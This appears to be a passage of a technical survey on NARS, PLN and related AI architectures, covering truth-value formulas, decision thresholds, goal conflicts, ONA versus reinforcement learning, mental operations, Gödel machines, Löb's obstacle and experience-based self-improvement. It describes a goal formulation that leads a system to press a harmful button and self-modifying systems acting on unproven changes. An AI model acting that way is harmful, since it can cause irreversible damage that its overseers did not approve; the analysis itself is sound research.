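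The agreement on induction depends on k. The NARS figure is PLN's figure divided by f₂c₁c₂ + k, where f₂ is the frequency of the second premise and c₁ and c₂ are the two confidences. Here k is 0.5 and the divisor is 0.504 + 0.5, or almost exactly 1, so the two figures nearly match. With k = 1, the divisor is above 1 whenever there is any evidence, so NARS always gives the lower figure.

Dropping the term probabilities is also a bigger step than it looks. PLN's usual deduction formula, for going from A → B and B → C to A → C, is

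s_AC = s_AB × s_BC + (1 − s_AB)(s_C − s_B × s_BC)/(1 − s_B)

The second part covers the As that are not Bs, and assumes that they are C as often as other things that are not B. It is never negative, so uncertainty about the term probabilities cannot make it average out to zero. If half of the things in the context are B and half are C, the full formula gives 0.54 instead of 0.42 in Goertzel's example. He argues that in induction, such a contribution becomes negligible once the system takes into account the contribution's very low confidence, but he does not calculate how low it would be.

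One difference he reports seems to be a mistake. For deduction, he got 0.232 from a variant of PLN that represents concepts as circular regions, because he divided by 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. His formula caps that divisor at 1, and with the cap the variant also gives 0.302.

Power is a doubtful basis for comparison. Goertzel equates it with NAL's expectation, but the two can differ widely. A statement that has failed all 99 of its tests has a power of 0, and so does an untested statement. With k = 1, NAL's expectation is 0.005 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

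Goertzel himself says that PLN and NARS diverge sharply once term probabilities are well known, most of all on induction and abduction. For example, suppose that robins are birds and robins fly, that robins make up 1 percent of birds and 0.1 percent of all animals, and that 20 percent of animals fly. PLN first uses Bayes' rule to find that a bird has a 1 percent chance of being a robin, then applies the deduction formula and concludes that about 21 percent of birds fly, little more than the 20 percent for all animals. From the first two premises, induction in NARS gives "bird → flyer" a truth-value of about ⟨1, 0.45⟩, which is an expectation of 0.72.

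NARS happens to be closer to the truth, since most birds fly. PLN errs because it assumes that other birds are no more like robins than other animals are. But if the first examples were penguins, the same step in NARS would give "birds swim" an expectation of 0.72 too, while PLN would stay close to the share of animals that swim. Which system does better depends on how typical the first examples are, and neither has that information at the start.

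Goertzel proposed larger simulations and tests of both systems on practical problems. Nobody appears to have published either by December 2026.

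## Committing to a plan that may be wrong

A system can express doubt in numbers, such as probabilities or NAL truth-values, but it still has to choose one action. A delivery robot that is fairly sure a side door is unlocked must either go to that door or go somewhere else. It can never certify the belief, so if it waited for certainty, it would never move. It therefore needs a rule for how sure it must be before it acts.

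### Desire-value and plausibility

In NAL a goal is an event the system tries to bring about through its own operations. Each goal has a desire-value, a pair ⟨f, c⟩ in the same format as a truth-value. Wang defines the desire-value of an event E as the truth-value of the statement E ⇒ D, where ⇒ means "implies" and D stands for the state the system desires, a summary of its current goals. D is a designer's device, not a statement in the system's memory, and it lets the system calculate with desires using its existing formulas for beliefs. With k = 1, a desire-value of ⟨1, 0.9⟩ means nine units of evidence, all in favour of the event.

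The system must also estimate whether it can bring the event about. *Plausibility* is the truth-value of the claim that there is some way to achieve the goal. It depends on beliefs that link a condition and an operation to a consequence, such as "if the robot is at the side door and pushes, it will be inside". Such a belief never lists every condition and consequence, so a highly plausible plan can still have side effects that the system has not recorded.

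### The decision rule

NARS works out the expectation of each pair. If d is the expected desirability of a goal and p is its expected plausibility, the system pursues the goal when

p(d − 0.5) > t

where t is a threshold that the designer chooses. The specification adds 0.5 to both sides, so a threshold of 0.3 here is 0.8 there. (It also swaps the names of p and d, but Wang's explanation of the formula makes clear which is which.) Subtracting 0.5 from d ensures that the system never pursues an event to which it is neutral or opposed.

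Suppose k = 1 and t = 0.3. The robot wants to be inside at ⟨1, 0.9⟩, and the plausibility of getting in by the side door is ⟨0.8, 0.9⟩. Then:

d = 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.5 = 0.95

p = 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.5) + 0.5 = 0.77

p(d − 0.5) = 0.77 × 0.45 ≈ 0.35

This is above 0.3, so the robot sets off. Three people then tell it, one after another, that the door is locked, and it counts each report as one unit of negative evidence.

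| Contrary reports | Plausibility | p | p(d − 0.5) | Does the robot go on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ⟨0.80, 0.90⟩ | 0.77 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 1 | ⟨0.72, 0.91⟩ | 0.70 | 0.32 | Yes |
| 2 | ⟨0.65, 0.92⟩ | 0.64 | 0.29 | No |
| 3 | ⟨0.60, 0.92⟩ | 0.59 | 0.27 | No |

The robot stops after the second report, when the product falls to 0.29. The third report lowers p to 0.59 and the product to 0.27. The specification has a rule for taking up a goal but none for dropping one, so the example assumes that the robot repeats the test whenever its evidence changes.

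With t = 0.3, the robot will not pursue a goal unless d is above 0.8, however reliable the plan, and p is above 0.6, however strong the desire. If t were 0.5 or more, the robot would never act.

A low threshold can also permit action on a plan that nobody has ever tested. When the system has almost no evidence about a plan, p is close to 0.5, so the product can be close to 0.25, and a threshold below that may let the plan through. With d = 0.95, an untested plan scores 0.225, which is enough if t = 0.2. One failure then lowers p to 0.25 and the score to 0.11, and the system abandons the plan. This is a reasonable way to find out which doors are open, since a failed attempt takes only a few seconds, but a terrible way to find out whether the robot can drive down stairs.

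### Plans with several steps

Most plans depend on more than one belief, and NARS combines these with the deduction rule, which turns premises at ⟨f₁, c₁⟩ and ⟨f₂, c₂⟩ into a conclusion at ⟨f₁f₂, f₁f₂c₁c₂⟩. Confidence therefore falls as a plan uses more premises, even when every premise has a frequency of 1. Five premises at ⟨1, 0.9⟩ give a confidence of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The expectation is then about 0.80, so the robot would still act on the plan. It would take 11 such premises to bring the score below 0.3.

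Less reliable premises have a much larger effect. The next table assumes that every premise is at ⟨0.9, 0.9⟩, that the system adds them one at a time, and that d is 0.95. The second column gives the chance that the whole plan works if each step actually succeeds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others.

| Premises | Chance that all hold | p in NAL | p(d − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
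| 2 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the system rejects a three-step plan that would work 73 percent of the time, but at 0.2 it accepts a ten-step plan that would fail about two times in three, and it would accept a longer one too. Both results occur because the expectation approaches 0.5 as confidence approaches 0. NARS therefore treats a long plan as if it had no evidence about it, even when its beliefs imply that the plan will probably fail.

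Trying the plan gives the system direct evidence about the whole sequence, which soon outweighs the weak deduction. In Wang's design, NARS also stores combinations of operations that prove useful as skills, so it does not have to plan them again.

ONA builds plans backwards from the goal. According to Hammer, it compares all stored rules that predict the goal and calculates how desirable each rule makes its operation under present conditions. If the best expectation is above the threshold, ONA carries out that operation. Otherwise it turns the preconditions of those rules into subgoals and repeats the process for them. *DriftScript* gives the example of an agent whose goal is to be inside a building. Unlocking the door requires a key, so the agent first picks up the key it can see. Longer chains may fail because the agent can run out of inference cycles or because no step reaches the threshold.

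### Goals that conflict

When an event serves one goal and harms another, NARS merges the event's desire-values from the different goals with the same revision rule it applies to conflicting reports. Suppose delivering a parcel gives "open the side door" a desire-value of ⟨1, 0.9⟩, while keeping the cat indoors gives it ⟨0, 0.5⟩, which is one unit of evidence against. The merged desire-value is ⟨0.90, 0.91⟩, and d falls from 0.95 to 0.86. With p still at 0.77, the score is 0.28, and the robot leaves the door shut.

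An advantage of this method is that several minor objections can add up to a refusal without anyone ranking the goals beforehand. But merging can also leave the system stuck. If the robot has equally urgent parcels for both ends of a corridor, turning either way helps one delivery and delays the other. If the evidence balances exactly, d is 0.5 for each turn and the robot stands still, although either turn would be better. The decision rule cannot break the tie without new evidence.

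### Why Wang delays the decision

Wang's design keeps beliefs and desires as matters of degree until the system has to act. A system that rounds them earlier loses information it may need. Rounding led the author in the preface paradox into a contradiction, and it would lead a robot to treat the ten-step plan as certain to succeed when its chance is 35 percent.

Rounding also makes it harder to revise a plan sensibly. If the robot had stored "the side door is unlocked" as a fact, it could only ignore the first contrary report or abandon the fact. With a graded belief, it could continue after one report and stop after two.

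The drawback is that no question is ever closed, so a system may spend much of its time reconsidering. This is a problem for NARS, which is designed to work when time is short.

### The case for intentions

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman made the best-known case for treating some questions as settled. He argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone who intends to catch the nine o'clock train stops weighing whether to travel and starts working out how to reach the station. They also rule out conflicting options, such as a meeting at nine, without comparing their merits again. This helps people with limited time and lets others rely on their plans. People can still reconsider a plan, but they need a reason to.

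Bratman and Wang both start from the limits of real reasoners but stress different ones. Because a reasoner's knowledge is insufficient, it has reason to keep a plan open to revision, but its insufficient resources are a reason not to revise the plan all the time.

Computer scientists turned Bratman's account into a design for software agents, called the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. A BDI agent stores its intentions separately from its beliefs and desires, and uses its intentions to decide which new options to consider. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished three levels of commitment in 1991. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up the intention if it believes success is impossible, and an open-minded agent gives it up if it no longer has the goal.

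NARS has no separate store of intentions, and its decision rule can make it switch back and forth. In the side-door example, the robot stopped after the second report that the door was locked, when the score was 0.289. If the third person says the door is open, the score rises to 0.301 and the robot sets off again. Another report that the door is locked lowers the score to 0.280, and the robot turns round again.

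A designer could reduce the wavering with a second, lower threshold for giving up. If the robot started above 0.3 and continued until its score fell below 0.25, it would stop only after four reports of a locked door. This adds some of Bratman's steadiness without requiring the robot to treat any belief as settled, but the robot walks further when the reports are right.

### Bold and cautious agents

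Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested in simulation how much it helps an agent to stick to its plan. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, which Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had presented in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). An agent moves around a grid on which holes appear and disappear, and it scores points by reaching holes before they vanish. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy for reconsidering plans to depend largely on the environment, and they made the speed of change adjustable so that researchers could test this.

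Kinny and Georgeff compared *bold* agents, which finished each plan before reconsidering, with *cautious* ones, which reconsidered at every opportunity. They measured effectiveness as the share of available points an agent scored. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed fast, cautious agents did better because bold ones kept heading for holes that had disappeared.

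An invented case shows the trade-off in numbers. Every hole is ten moves away when the agent chooses it, and is equally likely to vanish at any moment. The bold agent plans once and makes ten moves. The cautious agent plans again before each move. A third, watchful agent plans once but glances at the hole before each move, which takes no time, and plans again only if the hole has gone. The table gives the number of holes each agent reaches in the time it takes to make 1,000 moves.

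| | Bold | Cautious | Watchful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holes last 100 moves on average; planning takes a fifth of a move | 89 | 78 | 93 |
| Holes last 10 moves on average; planning takes a fifth of a move | 35 | 41 | 54 |
| Holes last 10 moves on average; planning takes as long as a move | 30 | 14 | 47 |

The first two rows reproduce the pattern that Kinny and Georgeff found. In the last row the world changes as fast as in the second, but planning is so slow that the bold agent wins easily. The watchful agent does best throughout because it reconsiders only when something relevant has happened. Real agents seldom have a signal that is so reliable and easy to obtain. A robot in a corridor cannot see from a distance whether a door is locked, and it has to learn which events are reasons to reconsider its plan.

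An agent also cannot certify how fast its world will change, so its policy for reconsidering plans depends on a learned belief, just as its plans do.

### Comparison with expected utility

Decision theory has a different rule for acting under uncertainty, called the principle of maximum expected utility. For each available action, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then chooses the action with the highest total.

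Wang's product looks similar, with p in the place of probability and d − 0.5 in the place of value. But NARS considers one goal at a time and decides only whether to pursue it. It does not need a list of all possible actions, which a system with insufficient knowledge may not have. Xu draws a related contrast with reinforcement learning, in which an agent usually picks the action with the highest expected return even if every expected return is negative. An agent based on NAL can instead do nothing when no operation has enough support.

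Doing nothing is a good default for a robot in a quiet office but a bad one in a fire. Suppose the room is burning and the robot has two exits, each with a p of 0.4. With d at 0.95, each exit scores 0.18, which is below a threshold of 0.3, so the robot stays where it is. An agent that maximised expected utility would try one of the exits, because staying is worse.

NAL's numbers also leave out how much is at stake. A desire-value measures the evidence that an event is desirable, and d can never exceed 1. Imagine that crossing a frozen pond has a 77 percent chance of saving the robot a minute, worth one point, and a 23 percent chance of sinking it, which costs 1,000 points. The expected utility is

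0.77 × 1 − 0.23 × 1,000 ≈ −229

so the robot should walk round. Under Wang's rule, with p at 0.77 and d at 0.95, the score is the same 0.35 that sent it to the side door. The danger can count only if the goal of not sinking lowers the desire-value of crossing, and this depends on how NARS reasons about things it wants to avoid.

### Wanting to avoid harm

Xu's paper of July 2026 shows that such reasoning can go badly wrong. NARS developers have often expressed "avoid hurt" as the goal "no hurt". Xu combines that goal with two beliefs about a button:

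1. If a light is on and the system presses the button, hurt follows: ⟨0.7, 0.99⟩.
2. If the system presses the button, no hurt follows: ⟨0.9, 0.99⟩.
3. The system's goal is "no hurt": ⟨1, 0.99⟩.

The beliefs are compatible if the light is usually off. A sensible agent would leave the button alone when the light is on, and would have no reason to press it at other times. But by deduction, the second belief and the goal give "press" a desire-value of ⟨0.9, 0.88⟩ and an expectation of 0.85. Pressing gets this high value because harm seldom follows it, even though harm would be no more likely if the system did nothing. When the light comes on, pressing usually causes harm, but the system may still press to avoid harm, because the support for pressing (0.9) is higher than the opposition (0.7).

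Xu traces the paradox to an ambiguity in the goal "no hurt." The goal can mean that the absence of hurt would contribute to the desired state, so anything that leads to that absence deserves support. It can also mean that hurt would lead away from the desired state, which gives no reason to press anything.

Giving "hurt" a desire-value with a frequency of 0 does not solve the problem, because the deduction function multiplies the frequencies into the confidence, so any conclusion about pressing would have a confidence of 0. Xu notes that some earlier practice used c₁c₂ for the confidence instead. With that formula, the system opposes an action that causes harm once in a hundred times as strongly as one that always causes harm.

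Xu's solution is to add *anti-goals*, which are events that the system tries not to bring about. An anti-goal has an *aversion-value*, the truth-value of the claim that the event implies the opposite of the desired state. If pressing leads to hurt and hurt is an anti-goal, then pressing also becomes an anti-goal. Anti-goals can only discourage actions, so Xu also adds a "prevent" operation, which turns the anti-goal "hurt" into the goal of preventing hurt. To learn that an action prevents something, the system has to compare what happens with and without it. For example, if a machine overheats with the fan off and stays cool with it on, turning on the fan prevents overheating.

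Xu tested the idea on four small cases in a minimal system. Each run lasted 160 working cycles. The system chose at random whether to press during the first 80 cycles, then acted on the goals it had derived for the rest.

| What happens when the light is on | What the system is told | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing brings food | Food is a goal | Pressed |
| Pressing brings hurt | Hurt is an anti-goal | Did not press |
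| Hurt comes unless the system presses | Hurt is an anti-goal | Pressed |
| Food comes unless the system presses | Food is a goal | Did not press |

Xu's theory predicts all four results. The last two cases are harder because the system must first learn about prevention. Xu compares this with a 2012 experiment by Marc Guitart-Masip and colleagues, in which people learned to act for a reward and hold back to avoid punishment more easily than they learned to hold back for a reward and act to avoid punishment. The two explanations are quite different, so the match is only suggestive.

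These tests do not include the paradox itself, which has mixed frequencies of 0.7 and 0.9. In Xu's account of the four cases, every rule the system learns has a frequency of 1. With mixed evidence, a weak form of the paradox seems to survive. Pressing in general leads to hurt 10 percent of the time, so deduction makes "press" an anti-goal at about ⟨0.1, 0.10⟩. Xu also lets the system turn an anti-goal into a goal by swapping the positive and negative evidence, which gives "press" a desire-value of ⟨0.9, 0.10⟩. Its expectation is 0.54, compared with 0.85 before the repair. The repair is still an improvement, because a sensible threshold would stop the system from acting on an expectation this low.

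The frozen pond case is more worrying. If "sink" is an anti-goal at ⟨1, 0.9⟩ and crossing leads to sinking at ⟨0.23, 0.9⟩, the same two steps give "cross" a desire-value of about ⟨0.77, 0.19⟩. So a 23 percent chance of losing the robot counts slightly in favour of crossing, because sinking is less likely than not. An aversion-value, like a desire-value, does not measure how bad an outcome would be.

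### ONA and reinforcement learning

The published comparisons between ONA and reinforcement learning all predate 2025 and used small tasks and mostly simple learners, so they are mainly of historical interest.

Hammer's 2022 study ran ONA and Q-learning ten times each on every task, for 10,000 steps. The first three rows of the table give success rates, and the last gives the amount of food collected.

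| Task | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without a "stop" action | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Robot on a grid | 91 | 87 |

The gap in Pong came from the "stop" action. In that version the bat keeps moving after a "left" or "right" command, so what happens next can depend on an earlier action that the current observation does not include. Q-learning consistently failed to learn when to stop, while ONA succeeded in seven of its ten runs.

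In *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*, Beikmohammadi and Magnússon (2023) used harder tasks and ran each method ten times for 100,000 steps. Q-learning did better at walking along a cliff, driving a taxi and playing Flappy Bird. ONA did better on all four versions of Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses ice without falling into a hole. Two versions were slippery, so the agent moved in its chosen direction only a third of the time, and Q-learning did not succeed reliably on these.

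The conditions were not quite equal. Q-learning used a learning rate of 0.7, so each new outcome largely replaced the previous estimate, which is a handicap when most moves go in an unintended direction. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon accept that other settings might have helped it. ONA received a signal only when it completed a task, and learned nothing from the other rewards and penalties. This may be why it did worse on the cliff, where a fall carries a heavy penalty, than on the lake, where the only reward is for reaching the goal. The experimenters also made ONA take a random action whenever it recommended none, so some of its exploration came from them.

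Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format*, tested what happens when a well-learned plan suddenly becomes wrong. They trained ONA and four reinforcement learners to balance a pole on a moving cart, then reversed the controls, so that "left" moved the cart right, and later restored them. Every learner's performance collapsed after the reversal. Only ONA performed about as well after the restoration as it had at first, which suggests that it had kept its earlier knowledge. Two of the others, Q-learning and a version of it that uses neural networks, reached the required standard faster after each change. ONA had only five runs, while most of the others had 30, and only ONA could choose to apply no force.

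Nobody appears to have published a newer direct comparison by December 2026, and Xu leaves a systematic one to future research. A useful comparison would vary ONA's decision threshold and make some mistakes much worse than others. Hammer counted a missed ball in Pong only as a miss, and the robot on the grid could not lose food it had already collected.

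## Self-monitoring and self-modification without proof

The learners in those comparisons changed what they expected of a cart or a frozen lake, but not how they learned. A system that also monitored its own reasoning and tried to improve it would learn about itself from experience, so it could not certify that knowledge either. A bad change to its reasoning could introduce errors into many of its later beliefs.

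### Mental operations

NARS does most of its internal work automatically, without reasoning about which tasks and beliefs to select. *NAL Specification* describes a further layer, in which the system receives sensor input about its own state, in the same formal language as its other input, and can act on that state. This layer supplements the automatic control and needs no new grammar or inference rules.

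Wang, Li and Hammer (2018) call these actions *mental operations* in *Self in NARS, an AGI System*. NARS treats them much as it treats a physical action such as opening a door. It can have the goal of carrying one out, learn when one is useful, and include one in a plan. The table lists the mental operations in Wang and colleagues' 2020 design of OpenNARS.

| Operation | What it does | Status in 2020 |
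|---|---|---|
| believe, want, wonder, assess | Turns a sentence into a high-priority judgment, goal, question about truth or question about desirability | Matched to a routine |
| remind | Raises the priority of a concept | Matched to a routine |
| observe | Runs a working cycle on a chosen input channel | Matched to a routine |
| feel | Reports an overall measure, such as satisfaction or busyness | Matched to a routine |
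| compile | Gives a short name to a complex term that the system uses often | Matched to a routine |
| tell, demand, ask, check | Sends a judgment, goal or question to another system | Matched to a routine |
| register | Connects an operation to a command of an outside device | Built-in commands only |
| doubt | Lowers the confidence of a belief | Proposed |
| hesitate | Lowers the confidence of a desire | Proposed |
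| assume | Adopts a belief without evidence, to explore what would follow | Proposed |
| count, compare, calculate | Does simple arithmetic | Proposed |

*Doubt* would let NARS lower its confidence in a belief, which the revision rule can only raise. Consider the mistaken report that ten websites copied, which NARS would hold at ⟨1, 0.989⟩. If the system learned about the copying, it could reduce its confidence in the report to 0.9, leaving the nine units of evidence that a single copy provides. One contrary report of the same strength would then balance it. But the system would have to judge the size of the reduction well. Halving the confidence would leave only about one unit of evidence, eight fewer than it should keep.

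Doubt also differs from caution, because lower confidence can raise a belief's expectation. If a robot assigns the truth value ⟨0, 0.9⟩ to the belief that it can drive safely down stairs, its expectation of success is 0.05. If it doubts this belief until the confidence falls to 0.5, the expectation rises to 0.25, and the stairs become a more attractive option.

*Hesitate* does the same to a desire. The delivery robot's desire to be inside was ⟨1, 0.9⟩, and the side door had a score of 0.35, above the robot's threshold of 0.3. If hesitating lowered the confidence of that desire to 0.7, the score would fall to 0.27 and the robot would stop, although it had learned nothing new about the door.

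Wang has also considered an operation called *expect*, which would check the input for a particular statement. Sensors report what is present, so a robot that looks at an empty shelf receives no report of a missing parcel. It can notice the absence only by comparing what it sees with what it expected. The 2020 design has no operation of this name, but it does part of this checking automatically by counting the failure of certain learned predictions as negative evidence.

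The published accounts differ on how much of this works. In 2018 Wang and colleagues included the doubt operation in the current design and wrote that the design "has been implemented". In 2020 Wang and colleagues still listed doubt and hesitate as proposals, because neither operation fitted revision, forgetting or the existing treatment of time. The 2018 example runs used OpenNARS and include want, wonder and feel. For most of the other operations, the 2020 document shows only that the developers had a routine in mind.

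### What the system can know about itself

NARS starts with a concept of itself that contains little more than its built-in operations. Wang and his co-authors summarise this as "*I* am whatever I can do and feel". Experience then adds beliefs about when each operation works, what the system's goals are and how others respond to it. These beliefs have truth-values like any others, and the system's concept of itself need not converge on a "true self".

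One of the 2018 runs shows how little evidence such knowledge can rest on. A user told Wang and colleagues' system that it did not want to get hurt, that running from a nearby wolf would keep it from getting hurt, and that a wolf was near. The system ran, and the user reported that it was unhurt. The feel operation then gave "I am satisfied" a truth-value of ⟨0.65, 0.90⟩. When the user asked how it could be satisfied, the system answered that running away from a nearby wolf would satisfy it, at ⟨0.59, 0.40⟩. With k = 1, a confidence of 0.40 corresponds to two-thirds of a unit of evidence. The system had evidence from only one episode, and something else in that episode could have caused the satisfaction.

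The record is incomplete as well as uncertain. NARS records that it is wondering about a question only if the question's priority is high enough, and these records compete with everything else for space and attention. Wang and his co-authors compare what the system records about itself to the tip of an iceberg. If a user later asks where a conclusion came from, the system may no longer have the answer.

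The system has to learn even the effects of its own mental operations. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may need to try them out, much as a baby babbles, and warn that this carries risks. For example, a system that experimented with doubt might weaken a well-founded warning before it had learned what doubt does.

### Who checks the rules?

Mental operations cannot change the meta level, so if a rule at that level is bad, the system will go on using it. Somebody else has to check the rules, and they need a clear standard for what makes a rule good.

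A classical logic is *sound* if its rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. NAL does not meet this standard and is not meant to, since induction from a few flying birds can suggest that all birds fly. Wang therefore redefines soundness so that NAL is sound if the truth-value of every belief correctly measures the support that the system's experience gives it. A sound system in this sense can still hold false beliefs. Russell's chicken, for example, could have been sound when it expected food from the man who had always fed it, even though he killed it that morning.

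To argue that NAL meets this standard, Wang traces each belief back to its origins. A user or a sensor supplies the truth-value of each input and is supposed to follow the definitions of frequency and confidence. The system computes the truth-value of each conclusion from those of its premises, using a formula that Wang designed to fit the same definitions. If the inputs and all the formulas are right, every derived belief is right too. He accepts that nobody can prove this formally. A soundness proof for a classical logic compares the logic's conclusions with a fully specified model, and an open system has no such model.

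The argument depends mostly on the formulas, and the history of NAL gives some reason for caution. For deduction from premises with truth values ⟨0.6, 0.8⟩ and ⟨0.7, 0.9⟩, the older formula gives the conclusion a confidence of about 0.63, or 1.7 units of evidence with k = 1. The formula in the specification gives 0.30, or 0.4 units. At most one of these can correctly measure the same support, and NARS could have used either formula for years without determining whether it was correct.

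Soundness can also fail even when every formula is right. When NARS counts the same evidence more than once, as with the ten websites, its truth-values are wrong by Wang's standard. "Sound" is probably best understood here as a design goal that NARS meets approximately.

Wang and colleagues object that proposals for thorough self-modification usually assume two things that AIKR rules out: that a system can be sure a change will improve its performance, and that it has enough computing resources to find out. They therefore keep the core rules of NARS fixed, although some numerical settings may change while the system runs. NARS can still build new skills by combining its operations, and it can revise or drop a skill that works badly.

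A fixed core protects bad rules as well as good ones. Xu found in 2026 that the usual way of expressing "avoid hurt" could lead a system to press a harmful button. Experience with the button would not have corrected the way NARS reasons about such goals. A person had to notice the problem and propose new rules.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the opposite policy in 2003. His *Gödel machine* may rewrite any part of its own program, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after proving that the change is worth making. One part of the program works on the machine's ordinary tasks while another searches systematically for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, environment, program and *utility*, the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

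The search looks for a theorem of one particular form:

utility of making this change now > utility of continuing without it for the present

When the machine proves such a theorem, it makes the change. Suppose a delivery robot has 1,000 minutes left to run and delivers a parcel every 10 minutes, so it can expect to deliver 100. A new route planner would take 20 minutes to install and cut the time per parcel to 8 minutes, which allows 122. The proof must also account for the chance that the robot would find a better planner later if it kept the old one for now. Once the proof does so, the machine has no reason to expect that the change will block a better one, which is why Schmidhuber could call such changes globally optimal.

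The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The axioms are true of the machine and its environment.
- The utility function expresses what the designers actually want.
- Some useful changes have proofs that the machine can find in the time it has.

The delivery robot would need an axiom implying that the new planner saves two minutes per parcel in these corridors. That is a claim about the world, so somebody has to learn it. Stating the axioms as probabilities would weaken the claim, but it would still need evidence. As in geometry, proof certifies only the step from the axioms to the decision, not the axioms themselves.

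The third assumption has been the practical obstacle. A Gödel machine that finds no proof changes nothing, so it avoids bad rewrites but may never improve. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a feasible implementation was not possible until powerful language-model agents appeared, and the systems that then adopted the idea dropped the requirement of proof.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

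A logical obstacle remains even for a machine with true axioms and unlimited time. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a theory T can represent its own proofs, then for any statement P:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

Löb's theorem limits what T can prove in advance about the reliability of its own proofs. T can prove "if P is provable in T, then P" only if it can already prove P. Gödel's second theorem is the special case where P is "0 = 1".

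Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-modifying agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A parent agent is considering whether to build a successor:

1. The parent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action achieves its goal.
2. The successor would follow the same rule and use the same theory T.
3. The parent cannot foresee each action that the successor will choose, so it has to approve them in general.
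4. The parent can prove that if the successor takes an action, then T proves that the action achieves the goal.
5. To conclude that the action really does achieve the goal, the parent needs to know that what T proves about such actions is true.

The parent cannot take the last step because, by Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves that this action works, then it works" only when T already proves that the action works. The parent would therefore have to work through the successor's possible actions itself, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can find solutions the parent has not thought of.

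If the parent used a stronger theory, T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, it could trust a successor that uses T. But that successor could trust only an agent with a still weaker theory, and the theory would weaken with each generation. *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016) reports that researchers at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA cite this loss of trust as one reason to look for an alternative to proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but thought these only partly solved the underlying puzzle. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

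The successor may still be reliable, because T may be perfectly trustworthy even if the parent cannot prove it. The obstacle also depends on the parent requiring proof before it acts. A parent that had observed 1,000 of T's predictions come true could trust the successor on that evidence, as people trust a calculator. That trust would be a learned belief, and the next case could still be different.

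### Small changes on probation

Bas Steunebrink, who worked with Schmidhuber at IDSIA, came to favour evidence of this kind. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber propose a class of systems they call *experience-based AI*. They complain that research on self-improvement usually starts with an agent and a proposed change and asks whether the agent can prove the change is good, which leaves out where the proposal came from. They also worry that a system might prove its changes correct with respect to a mistaken utility function.

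An experience-based system makes changes without proving anything about them first. According to Kumar, the changes have four features:

- They are *fine-grained*, so each affects only a small part of what the system does.
- They are *additive*, so the system puts a new piece of knowledge beside the old ones and overwrites nothing.
- They are *tentative*, so a new piece has little influence until experience supports it.
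- They are *reversible*, so the system can drop a piece that fails.

Suppose a delivery robot finds the side door locked on two evenings and adds the rule "after six, the side door is locked". At first the robot uses the rule only to make predictions, and it still tries the door. If the predictions keep coming true, the robot begins to plan around the rule. If the door is open on the next three evenings, the robot drops the rule and still has its earlier knowledge. NARS has more trouble undoing such a change, because it cannot remove a report from a belief once it has merged them.

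This process needs no proof system, so Löb's theorem does not apply. The system also never has to decide at a single moment that a change is good. The drawback is that it acts, at least a little, on changes that nobody has shown to be good.

### AERA

The proof of concept is AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, which Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues described in 2013. An AERA system starts from a *seed*, a small amount of code that contains its top-level goals and a few initial models, and builds the rest of its knowledge from experience.

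Each model links two patterns as cause and effect, for example "if the robot pushes the door, the door opens". With the same model, the system can reason forwards from an observed push to predict an open door, or backwards from the goal of an open door to make pushing a subgoal. It rates each model by how well its predictions turn out, builds new models when an outcome is unexpected, and stops using those whose ratings fall too low. It can also model its own activity in this way.

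AERA plans while it acts. It pursues many lines of reasoning in parallel and gives more computing time to those that seem more urgent or valuable. It can interrupt a plan at any point, act on the best one it has so far, and revise the rest as new observations arrive. This approach is similar to that of NARS, and Wang and colleagues compare how NARS builds skills with the self-improvement that Steunebrink's group describes.

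The main experiment tested whether an AERA agent called S1 could learn to hold a conversation by watching one. Two people acted out a television interview about recycling, pointing at objects such as aluminium cans and glass bottles as they talked about them. The designers gave S1 the general goals of interviewer and interviewee and a small vocabulary of basic categories, but no grammar. From the unscripted dialogue, S1 learned to use about 100 words in many kinds of sentences, to point at objects, and to use words such as "it" for something already mentioned. It could then take part in an interview itself.

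The conversation was modest even for its time, and any current language model does far better. The method is more interesting, because S1 built and revised its own models while it ran, and no one proved anything about them beforehand. The experiment is weak evidence about safety, since a mistake in an interview about bottles harms no one. It could not test what happens when a bad model does serious harm before its rating falls.

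### When one mistake is too many

A critic of experience-based AI can object that even when a system can fully reverse a change to itself, the effects outside the system may be irreversible. If a bad rule has already sent a robot down the stairs, dropping the rule restores the robot's earlier knowledge but doesn't repair the damage from the fall.

Small changes make such accidents less likely but cannot exclude them, because even a change as small as a single rule about stairs can cause one. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety when the feared event is rare. If a new rule causes a disaster once in 1,000 uses, the system has a 90 percent chance of using it 100 times without trouble. It would take almost 3,000 independent trials, under conditions that resemble real use, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the disaster at least once.

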